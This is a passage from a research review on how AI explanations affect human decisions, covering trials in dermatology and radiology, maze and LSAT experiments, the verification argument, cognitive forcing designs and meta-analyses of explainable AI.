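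The newest version attributes the effect to people accepting persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. An earlier version reports that evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's advice to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with reasons. But they may have clicked because they already had doubts, so this doesn't show that reading the advice more closely led them to override it.

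The earlier version also found that evaluators followed GPT-4 more often with reasons than without on subjective criteria, by 12 percentage points, while reasons made no difference on factual criteria. This held for both experts and non-experts. On a question of taste or promise, an evaluator has no fact to check a fluent argument against, and domain knowledge may not help much.

Reasons can also draw users' attention without changing their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations of scheduling advice looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They accepted about as much advice as they did without explanations, and were about as confident.

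### Laypeople and skin lesions

The dermatology trial is the most detailed comparison of written reasons with other displays. In its first part, 623 people with no medical background each judged 12 photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. The classifier was right about ten of the 12. One group saw its output with a confidence score. The other groups saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons from GPT-4V.

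| Shown to laypeople | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

(These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, gives the two main results as a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.)

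Written reasons had the largest effect in both directions. This fits Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which supporting details raised agreement with a chatbot's right and wrong answers alike. Laypeople who saw written reasons gained the most overall, even though the harm when the AI was wrong (21.1) was larger than the benefit when it was right (13.4), because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

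The table also shows how accurate a model must be for written reasons to beat the output with confidence. Written reasons add 4.8 points when the model is right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If people reacted in the same way whatever the model's accuracy *p*, the two displays would be equally good when

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p),

which gives *p* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. At 83.3%, written reasons come out ahead by 2.9 points.

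If the model is right only 58% of the time, however, people would do better with neither display. By the same calculation, showing the output with confidence improves on people's unaided judgement only if the model is right more than about 63% of the time, and showing written reasons does so only above about 61%. Written reasons would therefore produce more correct answers than the output with confidence for any model accurate enough to help these users.

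The trial found no significant overall difference between the displays, so the advantage is uncertain. When the AI was wrong, accuracy dropped more with written reasons, and this difference was significant (p = 0.035). The evidence for the extra harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for the net benefit. People might also react differently to a model they had often seen fail.

Laypeople benefited from deferring to the classifier because it was more accurate than they were. Across all displays, their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have reached 83.3% by copying every output. Anything that made them agree with the classifier more often was therefore likely to help on average, whether or not it helped them understand the case. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

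Other evidence also suggests that laypeople could not judge the reasons. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation, and when the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people did about 12 points better with written reasons than with heat maps. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more tentative reasons might have done less harm.

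The trial also found that the most deferential people had been less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but they counted people as deferential if their final answers were wrong on both of the images that the AI got wrong. Someone who would have misjudged both images without help also meets this definition, so part of the link between deference and lower accuracy comes from how they measured deference.

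### Doctors, and seeing the AI first

In the second part of the trial, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw a photograph of a skin condition and typed their three most likely diagnoses into a text box, which suggested matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by about 21 percentage points.

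The physicians gained most from the output with confidence, at nearly 26 points, and least from written reasons, at just under 18. This is the opposite of the laypeople's order, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Written reasons did make the physicians' confidence a better indicator of whether they were right, even when the AI was wrong.

Wrong outputs hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and Columbia DBMI calls expertise a firewall. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. Accuracy also doesn't capture cases where a physician follows a bad output by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

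Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher among the students (p = 0.04), and people with less expertise in skin disease were also more deferential. Experience probably helps, but the trial can't show that experienced doctors are safe from persuasive errors. At MIT Solve, experts responded to written reasons much as non-experts did.

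Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half the participants diagnosed each case alone and then saw the output. The other half saw the output with the photograph from the start, then reconsidered with the output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders, among laypeople and physicians alike.

The order did seem to affect deference. When the AI came first, the share of deferential laypeople was about 8 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant after statistical controls. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who saw written reasons. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of display and order, so each group averaged about 19 people and this increase amounts to roughly four of them.

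Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This could plausibly preserve independent judgement, but their results don't show that it improves accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors more when they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

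The radiology experiment has the most favourable result for written reasons. In it, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short history and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis alone from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

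| Shown to radiologists | Average length | GPT-4 right | Gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. No step-by-step text combined a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis.)

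Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain with the plain diagnosis (p = 0.04), though the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Length alone can't explain the benefit, because the list of five diagnoses was longer and helped least.

GPT-4's own accuracy is a more serious complication. Each group saw the result of a different instruction, and GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of 20 cases correctly with the step-by-step instruction, compared with 15 with the plain one. If the two versions differed on only one case, that case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The true share would be smaller, because some radiologists would have diagnosed it correctly despite bad advice.

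Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group was still significantly more accurate than the plain group (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasons had no significant effect. The second comparison controls for correctness more directly, but it uses fewer cases, and all the groups did well on them.

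Controlling for decision time and for the length of GPT-4's text and the radiologists' answers also reduced the advantage over the plain diagnosis, from 7.2 points to 2.5. The 2.5 figure may be too low, because the reasons might help by giving radiologists more to read and think about, and the controls would remove that part of the benefit.

The paper describes the advantage over the plain diagnosis as significant only at the 10% level when the analysis controls for the radiologists' experience and skills. It reports the same numbers (7.0 points, p = 0.081) for a different comparison, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

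The plain diagnosis also included some reasons. It averaged 63 words, and the published example summarises the evidence from the scans before naming the cancer. The experiment therefore compares long reasons with short ones, and can't show what radiologists would have done with only the name of a disease.

The paper attributes the benefit to step-by-step reasons helping physicians identify GPT-4's mistakes. The table supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasons, and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain version. The benefit over the plain version came from right diagnoses, which radiologists followed more consistently when they saw the steps.

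They also didn't seem to depend much on whether the steps were sound. They followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% when it contained an error. Perhaps they recognised on their own that the diagnosis was correct, or didn't read the steps closely.

The radiologists' results seem to conflict with those of the physicians in the dermatology trial, but neither difference is well established. The radiologists' difference comes from comparing groups of 23 and 24 who saw different diagnoses, and the physicians' difference was not significant. The radiologists also read a different kind of text, in which GPT-4 used the patient's history to support its own diagnosis of a scan. In the dermatology trial, GPT-4V was given only a photograph and another model's prediction, which it had to justify. A radiologist could therefore learn more from GPT-4's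 text than a family doctor could from GPT-4V's.

### Finding mistakes in displayed reasoning

The layout of the reasoning may affect how well people can check it. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and present its work in six formats. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats, then inserted one error into some of the texts. The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, had to say whether a text contained an error and, if so, in which step.

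| Format | Preferred overall | Inserted errors located | Correct texts flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| One of several sampled chains, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

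Participants did best with simple step-by-step reasoning. More of them preferred a plan followed by its execution, but they located little more than half of the errors with that format. They most often chose a series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, but they raised the most false alarms with it.

The differences in locating errors are large enough to take seriously, but the differences in false alarms are weaker evidence. Each participant judged one text per format in this task, and only about half of those texts were correct, so 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to about 2 of 26 people and 5 of 24. The formats also differed in length and wording, and the only errors tested were wrong calculations and false premises.

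Participants knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas chatbot users usually aren't. The study also didn't test whether people judge an answer better with reasoning than without it. Even the direct answers weren't an output-only condition, because they had to contain something in which a participant could locate an error.

If the displayed steps did not produce the answer, checking them can mislead the user. The user may reject a correct answer because one step is false, or accept an answer because every step is sound, even though the model reached it for some other reason.

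## Whether users check the output

Checking a model's reasoning for mistakes takes effort, and many users accept an output without doing so. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) attributes the mixed record of explanations to this problem, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the user check whether the output is right.

### The argument from verification

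The claim concerns complementary performance, and the argument runs as follows:

1. To do better than the model, a person has to accept its right outputs more readily than its wrong ones.
2. To do that, the person has to find out in each case, at least roughly, whether the output is right.
3. If finding out takes as much work as doing the task unaided, the person will either do the task, in which case the output adds nothing, or accept the output unchecked, which can at best match the model.
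4. So an explanation can produce complementary performance only if it makes checking the output cheaper than doing the task.
5. Most explanations describe how the model reached its output, which seldom shows whether the output is right.
6. So most explanations don't produce complementary performance.

Suppose a model classifies a large maze as solvable. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze or trust the model. If the screen also shows the path, the user can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. When checking is this quick, even a poor model is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model labels only 10% of images correctly, but users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right 82% of the time with the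 model (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

Forecasts are at the other extreme, because they depend on events that haven't happened yet. If a model predicts that a borrower will repay, a chart may show that income counted most, but studying the chart can't settle whether the borrower will repay. Two borrowers with identical records may get the same forecast, and one may repay while the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, it would then be appropriate to follow the forecast for one borrower but not for the other. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to call reliance appropriate when the model was *expected* to do better than the person. Their objection matters less for comparisons between experimental groups, since luck affects every group alike.

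The same kind of explanation can let users check the output in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. The background paragraphs in Goyal and colleagues' experiment also let readers check some answers by supplying a fact they lacked.

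For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider whether an explanation helps users check the answer more important than whether it is faithful. A path through a maze, for example, is equally easy to check whether or not the model used it to find the exit. But users also need enough knowledge to check. In older research on human groups, a member with the right answer could convince the others only if they knew enough to recognise it as right. This may partly explain why wrong written reasons misled laypeople more than physicians in the dermatology trial.

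### How well the argument holds up

Fok and Weld's main evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let users verify the model's output in five of these, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, the model's output and confidence score had also been enough to produce it without the explanation.

The pattern is weaker evidence for the theory because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. If "allows verification" means only "helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones", the theory is true by definition. For a proper test, researchers have to rate how much effort checking takes independently of the results.

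Premise 2 can also be challenged, because users can sometimes tell which outputs to doubt without checking any of them, as Dr Ito did with a confidence score. Fok and Weld mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. An explanation might give a similar warning, for example if a lung-cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld reply that such warnings are rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a user who spots the bad reason still has to solve the problem.

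Explanations can improve decisions without producing complementary performance, even when users can't check the answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants couldn't check the answer from anything on the screen. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. Everyone saw advice from GPT-5.1 that was based on each car's photographs and specifications and was right for 75% of the cars. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, and some saw written explanations.

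| Shown to participants | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations added 2.1 percentage points to accuracy with the overall advice and 3.8 points with the separate advice. Mishra and colleagues call this a rise in appropriate reliance, by which they mean the share of final decisions that were correct. Accuracy rose because people followed the advice more often and it was usually right, not because they got better at rejecting wrong advice. If they had reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 47% of the time, they would have made worse decisions with the full display than with the overall advice alone. Every group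 also fell short of the 75% accuracy they would have reached by always copying the advice, so the result is compatible with Fok and Weld's claim about complementary performance.

Explanations had a much larger effect in a task where readers could check the argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly.

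| Shown to students | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students followed more right answers, corrected more wrong ones and were more accurate than the model, which scored 60%. This is some of the best evidence that written reasons can help people catch errors. It fits the verification argument, since the question and the explanation are both in words, but the experts' explanations were also in words and helped significantly less. The study had only 20 students in each group and four wrong model answers, and no group worked without the model, so it can't establish complementary performance.

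More capable models don't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, so the working added little for people who could already do the mathematics. The researchers then used language models as judges to compare seven other models. The working of the more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because the judges missed more of the errors. This may be partly because stronger models make their mistakes on harder questions.

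Adding outside information helped the judges, but changing the style of the working or adding calibrated expressions of confidence didn't. For mathematics, the researchers had the model compare its working with other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions they used an external fact-check.

### Weighing the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly controlled how much effort it took to check the output. In their account, users choose whether to do the task alone, check the output or accept it unchecked by weighing the effort of each option against its benefits, often unconsciously.

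Suppose users earn 50 points for a right answer and lose points for effort, and the model is right 80% of the time. (The figures are invented.) Suppose also that users who solve a maze themselves always get the right answer, and that users who check the model's answer always notice if it is wrong and then have to solve the maze themselves.

| Maze and display | Cost of solving | Cost of checking | Value of accepting | Value of solving alone | Value of checking |
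|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, path highlighted | 2 | 2 | 40 | **48** | 47.6 |
| Large, path highlighted | 20 | 3 | 40 | 30 | **43** |
| Large, path described in words | 20 | 12 | **40** | 30 | 34 |
| The same, with right answers worth 100 | 20 | 12 | 80 | 80 | **84** |

On the small maze, the explanation makes no difference, because the user does best to solve the maze alone. On the large one, it pays to check a highlighted path but not a path described in words, unless the reward is higher. In general, if *R* is the value of a right answer, *p* the model's accuracy, *s* the cost of solving and *c* the cost of checking, then checking is better than accepting when

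c < (1 − p)(R − s).

The real experiments involved 731 people in total. Each maze was a grid of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares, with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

When people saw only the AI's answer, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but not on the small ones, as the account predicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected a reduction on the medium mazes but did not find one. In an exploratory analysis, highlighting also made people more accurate on the largest mazes.

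The format of the explanation also affected overreliance. A path written as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than a highlighted path on both medium and large mazes. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake obvious, overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong answers, so a larger group would probably have shown some overreliance.

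In a further experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and overreliance was lower at 50 cents. Finally, 76 people chose repeatedly between a maze worth 100 credits with only the AI's answer and a maze worth fewer credits with an explanation. The credits on offer changed after each choice to measure how many people would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

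These results are good evidence that overreliance depends partly on effort and reward. But explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, because one that crosses a wall is certainly wrong. Few medical or financial explanations reveal mistakes so clearly, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such tasks.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

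People may also rely on explanations without examining them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that users rarely assess each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. Just showing explanations would then increase trust, a possibility also raised by the diet-app experiment with empty explanations. The two accounts make different predictions about mazes.

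| Change | Prediction if users weigh effort | Prediction if explanations signal competence | Overreliance in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add directions that are slow to check | Little change | Rises | No difference found |
| Highlight the path on a large maze | Falls | Rises | Fell |
| Make the explanation's mistakes more obvious | Falls | Little change | Fell |

The directions in words are the most useful test of the competence account, because they look like an explanation but hardly reduce the work of checking the answer. They led to no more overreliance than the answer alone, which counts against that account. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features that might affect trust, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and giving no information about its accuracy. A string of directions may also look less impressive than a fluent paragraph.

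Chatbot experiments give more support to the competence account. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, supporting details made people accept wrong answers somewhat more often. If the details had only made checking easier, people should have accepted wrong answers less often or about as often as before. But the content of the details might have persuaded people, so the study doesn't show that their presence alone was enough to increase acceptance.

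The accounts are also compatible. A user's choice depends on how accurate the user *believes* the model to be. In the example above, checking is worthwhile if the user gives up less than 6 points to do it. If an impressive explanation raised the believed accuracy from 80% to 95%, the limit would fall to 1.5 points, and the user would no longer check even a highlighted path. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction between cues that make an answer easier to verify and cues that make it seem more authoritative.

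In the car-price experiment, agreement between the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications was a cue that seemed authoritative. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised users' agreement with right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut their rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

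Explanations can also affect users' confidence without changing how well they decide. Cohen and colleagues tested this with 27 students, who solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a heat map or a written explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
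| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation (p = 0.010). The explanation did not improve their accuracy further. This fits the idea that explanations reassure people whether or not they help. But no group answered a third time without an explanation, so some of the increase in confidence could have come from another look at the puzzle. With only 27 students, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy from the explanation.

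A separate study of 100 students found that adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly change accuracy on these puzzles. The contrast with the LSAT questions is consistent with the verification argument, since a verbal account of a visual pattern is hard to check. But the two tasks also used different models, which may explain the contrast instead.

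### What users bring to the decision

To catch a mistake, users need some idea of what the right answer would look like. In the puzzle experiment, students who were least confident in their first answer adopted a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident students.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with an AI. The paper defines *intuition* as beliefs that people bring to a decision from knowledge, experience or pattern recognition. Half of the participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. They judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, which was right in ten.

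Participants overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some already had a strong sense of the answer. One, for example, knew that truck drivers could be well paid and ignored a prediction of low income. Some disagreed with the explanation, for instance because they thought it gave too little weight to age. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable in that case.

The type of explanation affected how well participants could do this. For half of the cases with the AI, they saw how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's predictions and the true answers.

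| Accuracy | Alone | With feature contributions | With similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

When shown similar cases, participants did better than either they or the AI did alone. When shown feature contributions, they were more likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions than when they worked alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the feature contributions interrupted people's own thinking. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less".

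The similar cases seem to have worked largely as a warning. When the AI was wrong about a case and had also been wrong about both similar ones, participants reached the right answer 20 times out of 23. When it was wrong but had been right about at least one of the similar cases, they were right only 14 times out of 55. When the AI's prediction was right, it had never been wrong about both similar cases, so the warning was unusually reliable. This is another problem for premise 2, because an AI's record on similar cases can give users reason to doubt an output without proving it wrong.

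The exploratory study had 13 people per task, most of whom had experience of machine learning. It had no output-only condition, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the similar cases. The experiment by Casolin and colleagues showed that similar examples don't always help.

### Making users think first

Designers can try to make people examine explanations through *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance with, for example, a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. In one version, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see it, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Other participants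 saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or worked without AI. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The think-first designs reduced overreliance on this choice from 64% to 48%. Overreliance on the whole decision, including the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, but this drop was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs were still right far less often than people who worked without it.

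Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, people who had to think first were right in roughly 67% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. More underreliance therefore offset some of the reduction in overreliance. In the dermatology trial, too, final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis.

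Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlations between ratings and performance. In comparisons between groups, people rated the think-first designs as significantly more complex, but did not like or trust them significantly less. The designs also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than others. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole decision right significantly more often with the designs (11% instead of 2%), while the gain for other people (6% instead of 3%) was not significant.

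Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three think-first designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who dislike mental effort. It also cites research in which users saw only part of an AI's solution and had to work out the rest. They relied on wrong answers less than users given no explanation, but users shown the full solution relied on them even less, as one would expect if the full solution is easier to check.

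The kind of thinking a design asks for may matter more than how much it slows people down. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested designs for writing tasks in which an AI set out a plan and then produced a draft. Before judging the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would differ if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the task more mentally demanding, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Doing both brought no extra benefit and may have been worse.

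### Explanations that people would rather not see

Some users avoid explanations for reasons other than effort. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and divided a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk assessment, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it when one was available.

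Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the risk assessment and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they had read that it might involve race and gender. In a version of the study that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, which suggests that they weren't simply saving effort. An explanation that revealed bias would have made it harder to choose the more profitable borrower with a clear conscience.

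Users may therefore avoid checking because of what they might find out. Even if an explanation is easy to read and shows that a model is biased, the people whose decisions it should change may not read it. A lender that pays its staff according to repayments can't assume that they will look for bias just because an explanation is available.

People can also misjudge how useful an explanation would be. In Chan's second experiment, the AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants would now have grounds to discount the rating if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they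 were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, and rose (by 23.7%) only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

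## The average effect of explanations and how far it can be trusted

Individual experiments on explanations have found gains, losses and no change, often with too few participants to be sure of the result. Researchers have therefore pooled the experiments to estimate an average effect. The average benefit over showing the output alone is small and may be close to zero, but it combines results from very different tasks and users.

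### The first large tests

By 2021, several papers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that in all of these papers the model alone did better than people working with it. Explanations might have helped only by leading people to copy the more accurate model. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, where the model was right 84% of the time, and answered LSAT logic questions, where it was right 65% of the time.

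They recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After screening, about 100 people used each version of the display. The comparison group saw the model's output with a confidence score. The other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages for the reviews and short arguments for the logic questions.

Every group that used the model achieved complementary performance. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's output and confidence score, and 88% when highlighting for the model's answer was added. No explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any task. Scores on the beer reviews varied so little within each group that adding this highlighting is unlikely to raise accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

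On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations made people more accurate when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

The researchers also tried a display that added the case for the other answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

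*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used all three experimental groups. The 300 participants predicted either people's incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend. One group worked alone, another saw the model's prediction, and the third also saw a rule listing the facts that were enough to produce that prediction.

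On the income task, both groups with the model were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28), so there is no good evidence that the explanation contributed to the gain. On the reoffending task, neither display significantly changed accuracy.

Alufaisan and colleagues say that a lack of statistical power does not explain their result. That is fair for medium-sized effects, which they designed the experiment to detect. But they had only 50 people per group for each task, and an experiment would need about 1,900 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average that later research found.

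### Pooling the experiments

To combine tasks with different scores, researchers convert each result to a *standardised mean difference* (SMD):

SMD = (average with explanation − average without) / standard deviation of individual scores.

If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.50 is a gain of 5 points and an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points. Most meta-analyses use *Hedges' g*, a version of the SMD corrected for small samples.

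The same gain in accuracy can produce different SMDs depending on how many cases each person judges. Suppose everyone has a true accuracy of 75%. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points if they each judge 16 cases, and about 6 points if they judge 50. A one-point gain is then an SMD of 0.09 with 16 cases and 0.16 with 50.

In 2022, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues published an early attempt, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which found only nine suitable articles. It estimated that people with a model and an explanation did better than people working alone, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.59. The difference between people who had an explanation and people who saw only the model's output was an SMD of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

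The article also reports a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in another study would probably fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, so a designer could expect anything from a substantial loss to a substantial gain. The article counted each experimental treatment as a "study" and treated some groups that saw only a confidence score as having received explanations.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27. The analysis covers only classification tasks and compares different groups of people so that practice with one display can't affect results with another. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment.

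| Output and explanation compared with | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Output only, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Output only, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Output only, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
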